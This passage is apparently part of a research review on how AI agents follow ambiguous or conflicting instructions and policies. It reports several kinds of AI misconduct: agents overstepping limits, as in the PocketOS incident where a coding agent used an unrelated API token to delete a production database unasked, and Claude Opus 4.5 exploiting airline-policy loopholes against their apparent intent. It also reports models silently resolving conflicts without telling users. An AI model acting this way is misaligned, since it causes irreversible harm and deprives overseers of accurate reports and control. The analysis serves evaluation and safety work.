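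Both cases count as misreadings, because the handbook settled the question. But GPT-5.5 had evidently understood the rule, so stating it more clearly would probably not have helped.

### Obeying and interpreting

Designers of these benchmarks avoid unclear instructions. The annotators for *ConInstruct* revised pairs such as "150–200 words" and "brief", because nobody can tell whether they conflict. Ding and colleagues accepted only requirements with a clear yes-or-no answer. This makes sense, since designers can't mark an answer wrong if the text supports it.

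A high score therefore shows that a model follows unambiguous instructions. In the passport example, an agent that follows the instructions exactly sends an integer from 1 to 4 and may still put the task at the bottom of the list. To do better, the agent has to notice the gap in the text and decide whether to guess, check or ask.

Some benchmarks give no credit for asking for clarification. *HANDBOOK.md*, for example, tells its agents not to ask. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran coding agents in a mode where nobody could answer them, and Claude Opus 4.7 replied with a question instead of code in 25% of its runs. McMillan reported these runs separately rather than counting them as disobedience. A benchmark that scored only finished work would have counted them as failures, although asking may have been the better choice.

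### Whose instructions come first

When two instructions conflict, companies that develop models want the model to consider who gave them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source in what it calls a chain of command. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. These developers usually give their instructions in the system prompt. OpenAI acknowledges in the specification that its released models don't yet fully match it.

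Anthropic likewise distinguishes three "principals" for its model Claude: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on it, and the users.

The two companies also address what a model should do when its instructions don't cover a case. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with underspecified instructions should fill in details itself while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies heavily on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct the rules itself, and to find the best action in cases a rule would not anticipate. This is close to Fuller's purposive reading, although the document also lists a few things Claude should never do.

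Researchers usually place tool output below the user. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), for example, contains 2,688 scenarios based on two principles: the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks any content a tool returns. The second principle helps protect users from malicious instructions on web pages. It's harder to apply to tool documentation, because the same sentence can reach the agent in several ways:

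| How the agent gets "4 is the highest priority" | Rank the sentence would have |
|---|---|
| The developer puts it in the system prompt | Developer |
| The user includes it in the request | User |
| It is in a tool definition from an outside server | Unclear: the developer chose the server, but somebody else wrote the text |
| It is in a project file that loads automatically | Unclear: the user chose the project, but may not have read the file |
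| The agent finds it on a reference page | Tool output |

Ranking instructions by source determines whose wishes prevail, but it doesn't settle questions of fact. If a user believes that 1 is the highest priority and the current reference page lists 4 as the highest, the user's authority doesn't change how the software works. The agent should take its goals from the user and use the page as evidence of how to achieve them. By contrast, "Always try this tool first" is a wish of the tool's author, so it should rank low. A model that ignored all low-ranking text would avoid obeying such wishes but would also miss facts it needs.

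Ranking instructions by source can't resolve a contradiction within a single file. In documentation quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, Anthropic warns that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily" if two rules contradict each other. Finer rankings could settle more conflicts, but models have trouble applying them. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority, and even frontier models were right only about 40% of the time.

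### What models do with contradictory texts

He and colleagues wrote requests that no answer could satisfy, such as one for an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. They first asked models whether each request contained a conflict, then gave them conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave conflicting roles to five small and mid-sized models. For instance, they instructed the models to act for both the buyer and the seller without specifying which role came first.

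| Models | Recognised the conflict when asked | Told the user during the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | F1 score of 85% | 2.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | F1 score of 87% | 45% |
| Five models with conflicting roles | 72% | 22% |

The models usually recognised a conflict but often didn't tell the user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet asked for clarification in 36% of cases, and in another 9% it pointed out the conflict and chose a solution itself. In the role experiment, a further 36% of answers mentioned some tension without saying that the roles were incompatible. These are older or smaller models, so the strongest current ones may report conflicts more often.

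In *Silent Arbitration*, 45% of answers followed one role and dropped the other, while 30% looked like compromises. About a third of those still favoured one side. In the buyer and seller case, 48% of answers clearly took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's. A user who saw only the answer could not have known that the model had made this choice.

Two contradictory descriptions of a tool rarely allow a compromise. If one page gives 1 as the highest priority and another gives 4, a value in between is wrong under both. The agent has to choose which page to follow, test the tool or ask, and telling the user about the contradiction takes only a sentence.

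Ding and colleagues examined which source an agent follows when two conflict. They wrote 32 tasks, each with one contradiction, and didn't give the models any ranking of the sources.

| Conflict | Share of runs following the first source, across eight models |
|---|---|
| System prompt or project documentation | 61–94% |
| User or project documentation | 67–96% |
| User or system prompt | 40–64% |

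Project documentation ranked last for every model, but the order of the other two sources varied by model. Each row covers only about ten tasks, so the exact percentages mean little.

McMillan tested a contradiction between two files and found no measurable effect. One file required coding agents to start every new function with the comment `// @tracked` and explained that it was for an audit system. In some sessions, a second file banned all comments inside functions except documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 63.7% of functions without the ban and 64.1% with it. It may have treated the specific rule as an exception to the general one, which would be a sensible reading, or it may have paid little attention to the second file. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

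### Do AGENTS.md files help?

Repository instruction files such as AGENTS.md combine facts about a project with rules for working on it. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' agent instructions. Whether the files help agents solve problems is therefore a separate question from whether agents follow the rules.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects. The agents tried each task with the developers' own instruction file, with one written by a language model, and with none. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by 2, but neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value of 0.21 for the developers' files implies a margin of error of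 nearly four points, so their true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about six points.

Agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. They also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain why generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%. Project overviews didn't lead agents to the relevant code any sooner, probably because agents can find it by searching.

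A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though it could rule out only gains above 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasted test runs. The evidence on running time and token use is mixed. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which an AGENTS.md file was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. The effect may depend on the file's contents, since providing the right test command saves work, while requiring extra tests adds to it.

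Measuring success on programming tasks also leaves out much of what these files are for. A rule about naming or comments can matter to a project even if a program that breaks the rule passes its tests.

### Do agents obey them?

McMillan's `// @tracked` comment is a good test of whether agents follow instructions, because no agent wrote it unless a file required it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines and 64% when it had 500. The rule's position in the file also made no detectable difference. This is evidence against strict length limits, at least for one simple rule.

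The task itself mattered more. Agents added the comment to 71% of functions when building a new page but only 45% when reorganising existing code. The odds of adding it also fell by about 5.6% on average with each function they wrote. McMillan noticed this decline only during the analysis, and one of the three longer tasks didn't show a steady fall, so the decline needs a separate test.

The wording of a rule can also affect whether agents follow it. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four equivalent wordings of a similar rule in the files for 86 tasks. A session counted as compliant only if every new or changed function had the required comment.

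| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment" to every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify" a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify" a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% with every wording. The conditional version did worse than both direct versions for all three models in the table. The test used only one sentence per style, so the result may not hold for conditional rules in general. Still, a model that responded only to meaning would have treated all four wordings alike. As with tool descriptions, the effect of emphasis varied between models. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b and hurt Claude Sonnet 5.

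Voria and colleagues had a language model write small programs to check whether agents followed individual instructions, then ran them on code changes that agents had made in real projects. Of 2,053 instructions, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%. But half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and a quarter to just one, so an instruction could easily count as "always" or "never" followed. When a researcher inspected 94 of the checking programs, only 71% tested the instruction correctly. Many of the faulty ones treated an example in the file as a requirement, so some of the apparent violations are probably measurement errors. Some of the apparent compliance may also be coincidence, since an agent can match a project's style by imitating the existing code.

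Agents may also never see a rule if it is in a file that doesn't load automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on open-source projects that restrict contributions made with AI. Agents opened the policy file in 3.5% of 347 runs without help. Once told to disclose the use of AI or run a check, they generally did so. But Tsuchida and colleagues report that none of the four models tested ever obeyed rules that required them to give up the contribution, even when the prompt contained the exact text.

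The paper's explanation is that models are good at finishing tasks, while these rules require them to stop. The ranking of sources may also contribute. The user asked for a fix that the project's file forbids, and agents in Ding and colleagues' conflict tests usually put the user first. But an agent can report the ban whichever instruction it follows, and the user would probably want to know about it before submitting the fix.

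## Policy documents that allow more than one reading

Instruction-following benchmarks use clear instructions where possible. Real policy documents have gaps, so an agent can understand every sentence and still have to guess what the organisation wanted. The τ-bench benchmarks have become useful for studying this problem, largely by accident. Their designers intended each task to have one right outcome, but later researchers found tasks where the policy arguably supports two.

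### One customer, one policy, one expected outcome

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built two simulated businesses, an airline and an online shop. A task runs like this:

1. A language model plays a customer. It follows hidden instructions about who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead.
2. The agent talks to the customer. It has the company's policy in its system prompt, and tools that read or change a database of bookings or orders.
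3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected one and checks that the agent gave the customer any required facts.

The conversation can take any course, but only one final state of the database counts as a success. An agent therefore fails if it makes a reasonable decision that the designers didn't have in mind. Yao and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting the customers' instructions after trial runs until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They also ran each retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with low success rates. But repeated runs of one model mostly show how that model reads a clause, so a second reading can go unnoticed if the model always reads the clause the same way.

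The airline's policy requires more interpretation than the shop's. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the shop's rules are close to common sense.

Those scores are old, and Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reported in 2026 that frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in both domains. At that level, a handful of tasks with disputed answers can determine which model scores higher.

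### Upgrade first, change the flight afterwards

Suppose a customer has a basic economy ticket, the airline's cheapest class, and wants a different flight. Three rules in the policy matter:

- "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
- Other bookings can change flights if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same.
- All bookings, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights" if the customer pays the difference.

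An agent could upgrade the ticket to economy under the third rule and then change the flight under the second. The policy doesn't specify whether an upgraded booking still counts as basic economy. The software accepts both calls, but that doesn't resolve the question, because the policy states that agents must check the rules themselves.

Cao (2026) points out in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* that "without changing the flights" is also ambiguous. It could mean that customers may change cabin only if they keep their flights, or that changing cabin doesn't require changing flights. The two-step route arguably satisfies even the stricter reading, since the flights stay the same during the upgrade.

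The policy would be easier to interpret if it gave the purpose of the ban. The upgrade serves that purpose if the airline wants people who need flexibility to pay for it, but defeats it if the airline wants cheap tickets to stay fixed whatever happens.

### Anthropic's two judgements

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, found this route without being told to look for it. In the example in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the customer was distressed, and the benchmark's expected response was a refusal. The model noted the ban, reread the rule on cabins and concluded that the two steps would cost more but were within the policy. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" because the policy allowed each step, and attributed the failing score to a benchmark that hadn't accounted for it. It added that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints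 could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives in unintended ways.

In the system card, a technical report on the same model, Anthropic is more critical and describes the behaviour as exploiting loopholes, even where this conflicted with the policies' "apparent intent". Its reason was that customers ended up with changes the airline had banned for their tickets. The card lists a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. Anthropic thought the model used both loopholes out of empathy. The model's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking" when a customer had to reschedule after a death in the family.

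In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the release, Zvi remarks that the card doesn't state Anthropic's opinion of the behaviour. The card does call the results "nuanced" and credits the model with genuine helpfulness, so it differs from the announcement mainly in emphasis, since the announcement focuses on the steps, much as a literal reader would, and the card on the result.

Neither judgement follows from the text alone. The card describes the policy as meant to prevent an outcome, but the policy bans a method and doesn't state its purpose. Since the document leaves the question open, the upgrade wasn't a misreading. Some variants are harder to defend. The card mentions that the model could downgrade the ticket again after changing the flight, which would give the customer the flexibility without the higher fare. Cancelling and rebooking is defensible only if the policy allows the cancellation,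 as it does within 24 hours of booking. In Yao and colleagues' example of a correct answer, the agent refuses to change a basic economy ticket and offers to cancel and rebook within that period.

Anthropic also tested a version of the policy that stated its intent, which was to prevent any path to modification. The behaviour disappeared, so the model could evidently respect that intent once it was stated.

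Anthropic then corrected a range of faults in the airline tasks, including the loopholes, and ran its models again:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Two models that had tied on the original tasks were now ten points apart. Anthropic had an interest in correcting a test that lowered its new model's score, but outsiders also found many faults. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a project that evaluates agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline benchmark.

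### An audit of the policy itself

Most of those corrections concern individual tasks. Hongliu Cao of the travel technology company Amadeus also audited the policy documents, using τ²-bench, a 2025 version with 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. Cao defines a policy loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written text. If the expected answer is wrong under every reading, the fault is an annotation conflict, and the answer needs correcting.

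The audit, published in September 2026, had two stages. In the first, Cao reviewed each policy clause by clause, with AI assistance and before looking at any results, to check whether each clause covered a given situation, dealt with edge cases, combined clearly with other clauses, and relied on unstated assumptions. The second stage covered tasks that agents had failed. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or did not cover the situation, and a competent human could have defended the same decision.

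Cao found 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's, and sorted them using five categories:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy doesn't address the situation | Cancelling and rebooking to get around a ban on changes | 4 |
| Silence on an edge case | A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary | Whether a customer must name a payment method when the price difference is zero | 6 |
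| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on something undefined | "Within the last 24 hours", with no starting point | 4 |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear, but not whether one can follow another | Upgrading and then changing the flight | 3 |
| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules contradict each other | None that qualified | 0 |

The last category is empty because its only candidate, a rule about travel insurance, turned out to be an annotation conflict.

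Cao then compared the loopholes with 1,968 runs by three models from 2025, which had attempted each task four times. Five of the loopholes had affected results, in seven of the 50 airline tasks:

| Task | Open question | Expected answer | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compensate for a delay if the customer keeps the booking? | Pay $50 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 |
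| 27 | The same | Pay $150 | 0/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| 5 | Offer compensation when it is unclear that the customer wants a change? | Don't pay | 4/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 13 | Cancel and rebook to get around a ban? | Transfer to a human | 2/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| 29 | The same | Change the booking | 0/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| 32 | Upgrade, then change the flight? | Do it | 1/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| 45 | The same | Refuse | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
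| **Average, these seven** | | | 32.1% | 42.9% | 35.7% |
| **Average, other 43** | | | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |

The benchmark's expected solution to Task 32 was the upgrade workaround, which had lost Claude Opus 4.5 marks elsewhere. An agent that took this route in Task 45 would fail, so it could not pass both tasks by always upgrading or never upgrading.

The transcripts show models disagreeing with each other and with themselves. In Task 32, Kimi-K2-Thinking acknowledged that the customer could upgrade but held that the ban on changes would still apply. In one run of Task 45, it took the upgrade route anyway. In Task 27, GPT-5 read the compensation rule as requiring a change to the booking, so it changed the flights and then paid exactly the expected $150. It failed because the expected database contained no flight change. One unexpected change like this is usually enough to fail a task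 on this benchmark. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional deviation in a call that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks.

### Is it ambiguity or difficulty?

Cao argues that the low scores come from ambiguity rather than difficulty. GPT-5 did best on the other 43 tasks but scored 32.4 points lower on these seven, while the other two models scored about five points lower. Cao reasons that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model's score should have dropped the least. Success on the seven also varied 1.62 times as much between repeated runs of the same task as it did on the other 43.

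However, seven tasks is a small sample. GPT-5's success rates on them range from 0% to 100%, and a standard 95% interval for their average runs from about zero to 67%, which just includes its 64.5% success rate on the other tasks. Cao calculates intervals by resampling individual runs, which treats four attempts at one task as independent evidence and makes the result look more certain than it is.

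The task selection also favours the conclusion. Cao confirmed loopholes only on tasks with at least one failed run, so every task that all 12 runs passed went into the comparison group. This raises that group's success rate and lowers its variation.

A strong model can also show the largest drop simply because a task is very hard, since the model that usually succeeds most often loses the most when every model fails. Tasks 2 and 27 fit this pattern, with one success in 24 runs between them. Without those two tasks, the three models together passed 30 of 60 runs, or 50%, compared with 51% on the unaffected tasks, so nearly all of the average drop comes from one clause about compensation.

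That clause may not be ambiguous. It covers a customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel, and it lets the agent offer a certificate after "changing or cancelling the reservation". Cao thinks "after" might describe only the usual order of events. Most readers would probably read the change or cancellation as a condition for the certificate, as GPT-5 did. Princeton HAL likewise treats answers that issue certificates without the required preconditions as errors in the answer key, and excludes those tasks.

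Some failures were unrelated to the policy. None of Kimi-K2-Thinking's four runs of Task 2 reached the question of compensation, mostly because of repeated tool errors. In Task 32, each model failed one run because it made the upgrade and the flight change in a single call instead of two.

On the five remaining tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 45% of the time, still well below its usual rate, while Kimi-K2-Thinking succeeded 60% of the time, above its usual rate. We would expect this pattern if the models defaulted to different readings of the policy, but not if the tasks were equally hard for every model. With only five tasks, it could still be chance. The transcripts are better evidence than the averages because they show models citing the same sentences for opposite decisions. Ambiguity clearly caused some of the failures, but we can't tell from this sample how much of GPT-5's 32-point gap it explains.

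### Why the retail tasks were unaffected

The shop's policy is ambiguous in two places, but neither ambiguity changed a result. The policy limits agents to one call to the modification tool per order but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. It also leaves unclear whether a customer can later cancel or return a modified order. Once an agent modifies an order, the order's status changes and the tools reject further calls, so the agent cannot act on its own interpretation in either case.

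Cao counted 32 validation checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. The airline's rules are also harder to build into software because they depend on one another through cabin class, insurance and membership. Cao concludes that a loophole affects behaviour only when the text is ambiguous and the tools are also permissive. This explanation fits the evidence on machine-checkable constraints, but Cao acknowledges that the effects of complex rules and weak checks can't be separated by comparing only two domains.

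The shop's software doesn't enforce all of its policy, either. The policy allows exchanges only for a different option of the same product. In the 2024 code that Yao and colleagues published, the exchange tool checks that the new item is the same kind of product and in stock, but not that it differs from the old one. An agent can therefore replace a broken chair with an identical one. The policy forbids this exchange, but the answer key lists it as correct. Cao didn't count this as a loophole because the text is clear. It's still a policy gap as Choi and colleagues use the term, since the written rule differs from what the shop apparently wants.

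### Two repairs for one clause

In March 2026, Sierra published a new version of the benchmark with revised tasks. The *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits many of the corrections to an audit by Amazon and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. Cao compared the files and found that Sierra had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones, without changing either policy.

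For the upgrade question, Sierra changed what the customers want. In Task 32, the customer now asks the agent to upgrade first and change the flight separately, which the agent should do. In Task 45, the customer now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, and the agent should refuse the change. Cao describes these as opposite answers to the same question.

They aren't strictly contradictory, because a rule that agents may use the upgrade route when a customer asks for it would fit both. Cao suggests a similar rule, that agents shouldn't propose an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. But neither revised task covers a customer who hasn't thought of upgrading and would accept if the agent suggested it, so a new task with such a customer would raise the same question.

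One more sentence in the policy would resolve the ambiguity, but someone has to decide which sentence to add. The wording that Anthropic tested bans every way to change a flight, while Cao's allows one on request. Either would make the benchmark consistent, but an agent can't tell from the existing policy which one the airline prefers, however carefully it reads.

### A benchmark without a single right answer

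Cao also recommends that benchmarks accept several outcomes where a policy truly allows more than one reading. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on that principle, using Amazon's published returns policy. For example, customers can return items "in unused condition", but it's unclear what counts as unused for a given product. The researchers wrote 40 return requests that depend on such phrases and paired each with ten simulated customers. The agent could give a full or partial refund, offer a gift card or replacement, refuse, or pass the case to a human.

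Four models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, often resolved the same cases differently. Each model's results were more consistent across its own runs than with the other models' results, so the differences weren't just random variation between runs. Two human annotators also differed substantially when they marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of the tasks.

Extraverted and neurotic customers also got more favourable outcomes than agreeable ones. A shop might tolerate two agents interpreting "unused" differently, but it would probably not want refunds to depend on how forcefully a customer complains.

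### Learning the rules from a tester

If the text can't settle a question, an agent might learn the answer from someone who knows what the organisation wants. In *PolicyBank*, published in April 2026, Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that four frontier models consistently failed and compared the written policy with the expected answer. Where the two disagreed, other auditors had corrected the answer. Choi and colleagues kept it, and treated it as what the company really wanted. Their three kinds of gap, introduced earlier, led to new tasks such as these:

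| Kind of gap | Written rule | Expected answer | One of the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Insurance covers cancellation for health or weather reasons | Accept other reasons too | A customer who has lost their job wants to cancel and doesn't know they are insured |
| Missing exception | Exchanges must be for a different option | Replace a defective item with an identical one | A cycling helmet arrives with a crack |
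| False dependency | Compensation for a delay applies if the customer wants to change or cancel | Pay either way | A silver member complains about a delay but wants to keep the booking |

Ten original tasks had such a gap. For each, the researchers wrote a simpler version, one with a different customer or item, and a harder one, which made 30 new tasks. PolicyBank then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts an original task. It can look up notes on how the policy applies to each tool.
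2. A developer reports whether it succeeded and explains what it should have done, for instance that compensation doesn't depend on a change to the booking.
3. A second model reviews the conversation and the feedback, and adds or revises a note. The note covers when the rule applies, what to verify, who qualifies and what to do.
4. The agent attempts the three related tasks.

The researchers compared this with three existing memory methods. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory reuse what worked in successful runs, while ReasoningBank also draws lessons from failures. The table shows success on the new tasks:

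| Agent and domain | No memory | Synapse | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 1% | 2% | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 30% | 33% | 31% | 45% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 31% | 36% | 39% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 47% | 27% | 30% | 45% | 78% |

Two existing memory methods had near-zero success with Gemini on airline tasks. The paper's summary reports this for existing memory methods in general, but the other results in the table were higher. PolicyBank did best in every row and didn't reduce success on the original tasks.

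The researchers also gave Gemini human-written clarifications of the airline rules, which they call a human oracle. Gemini succeeded 74% of the time with PolicyBank, 90% with the clarifications and 1% with neither. PolicyBank therefore closed 82% of the gap between 1% and 90%. Gemini was less consistent with PolicyBank than with the clarifications. Its chance of passing the same task four times in a row was 48% with PolicyBank and 87% with the clarifications.

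Most of the improvement depended on the developer's explanations. When the feedback was only pass or fail, success fell to 31%, not far above ReasoningBank's 23%. The second model also got some help from its instructions, which included hints that came close to revealing two of the three answers in the table. One hint was that policy phrases such as "if user wants to X" often describe when to check eligibility, not a condition for being eligible. The other used insurance with overly narrow cancellation reasons as an example of a gap.

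### More faithful, or better fitted to the tester?

If following an ambiguous rule faithfully means doing what the organisation wants, a developer's explanation is often better evidence of that than the rule's wording. An agent that revises its reading after hearing the explanation can therefore follow the rule more faithfully, just as a new employee can after a supervisor explains how the shop handles broken chairs.

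The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the feedback and the scoring follow the same answer key. An agent that understood what the airline wants would get the same score as one that had only learned what this tester rewards. The related tasks test whether a lesson carries over to another customer, but not whether the lesson is right.

The compensation rule shows how a task's expected answer can differ from the airline's policy. Choi and colleagues thought the airline's true policy was to pay compensation even without a change of booking, because the answers to Tasks 2 and 27 required it. Sierra's revision reversed both answers, so an agent that pays in those tasks now fails, although the airline's policy has not changed. The 2024 version of the policy also tells agents not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, yet in some of the new tasks the agent should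 offer it without being asked. To succeed, the agent had to learn to disregard two written conditions, the change of booking and the explicit request, because one tester said so.

Feedback can also make a note too broad. After the feedback on insurance, PolicyBank's revised note led the agent to allow a voluntary cancellation that the answer key rejected. Another correction narrowed the note to unforeseen reasons. In real use, the airline would have paid for that refund, and somebody would have had to notice the mistake before the note could be corrected.

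A better test would separate the company's wishes from the tester's feedback. Researchers could write down those wishes in advance, let some of the feedback contradict them, and see whether the agent adopts the mistake, asks about it or reports that it conflicts with the policy. They could also include more cases where a learned exception shouldn't apply. Choi and colleagues list noisy and adversarial feedback as future work. Their design assumes a trusted developer, which matters because anyone who can give the agent feedback can in effect rewrite the policy.

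PolicyBank's notes are at least written in plain language, so the organisation can read them and add the ones it agrees with to the policy. Choi and colleagues argue that the hard part is finding the sentence that needs changing, and the agent's failures and notes are useful for that even if the agent isn't allowed to resolve the ambiguity alone.

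## Incidents and issue reports

In most of the experiments described above, an agent's mistake had no effect outside the test. Reports of real incidents show how much damage an agent can do when it is wrong about a tool and has access to a company's live systems. They are much less useful for explaining why the agent was wrong, because nobody controlled the conditions to separate the possible causes.

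### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, customers and vehicles. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one that its customers depended on. The fullest account is Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder. According to Crane, it happened like this:

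1. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, a secret string that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
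4. It sent one request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Railway's API carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which was gone in nine seconds.
5. The backups disappeared too, and PocketOS had to restore a copy that was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these companies reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

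Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive found out.

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, though some reports date it a day later. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and mentions that Railway had promoted its new MCP server on 23 April, the day before the incident. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) has "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday, and Leib also places the incident a day late.

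### What Railway's documentation covered

Whether the agent misread anything depends on what Railway had published. A copy of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* page from 14 April, ten days before the incident, contains the sentence "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." An agent that had opened this page would have known it couldn't undo the call.

The page is less clear about whether deleting a volume in staging also affects production, a point on which the agent later said it had guessed. It distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is a "volume in a specific environment", and lists the delete operation for volumes. A careful reader could infer that the call removes a volume from every environment, but the page doesn't state this.

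Elsewhere, Railway's documentation described a 48-hour window for recovering deleted volumes, which could give a reader false confidence. In antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer describes using the same API call on 13 April to resolve a conflict between two volumes, but deleting the wrong one and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only deletions through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. The thread doesn't mention an AI agent, so a person may well have made this mistake without one.

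The documentation on backups was ambiguous. Crane cites a caveat in Railway's *Backups*, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which had been there since at least February. But "wiping" a volume may not include deleting it. The reply in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), a support thread from the following month, treats the two as different operations.

The deletion was also less final than the documentation suggested. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the call made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies offsite in case of disaster. An agent should still have treated the deletion as permanent, because neither the agent nor PocketOS could reverse it.

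Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access and that nothing warned him of this when he created his. But Railway's *Use the Public API*, in an older copy from November 2025 or earlier, states that a personal token "will have access to all your resources", and describes a narrower token for teams. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, another customer, jjao, hadn't realised that workspace and account tokens were different.

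Crane's broader complaint is more convincing. The current version of Railway's *Public API* page lists account, workspace and project tokens. These differ in where they work, but none is limited to a single kind of operation, such as managing domains. A token restricted to staging would have protected production, but a token for production might still have allowed the deletion.

### Sorting the causes

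Several things went wrong at once, and the evidence for each differs:

| Possible cause | Did it contribute? |
|---|---|
| Unread documentation | Probably. The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. |
| Misread documentation | There is no evidence that it misread a Railway page. It does seem to have broken a project rule against guessing. |
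| Missing documentation | Partly. The API page covered permanence but not the effect on other environments. |
| Excessive permissions | Yes. A token created for managing domains could delete production data. |
| Absent confirmation | Yes. The API deleted the volume at once, while the dashboard asked for confirmation and allowed 48 hours to undo it. |

The last two rows are the most reliable because the two sides agree on them despite their opposing interests. Crane blames Railway and Cursor. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" in his statement to Leib, but he confirmed that the token had full permissions and that the API lacked the delay.

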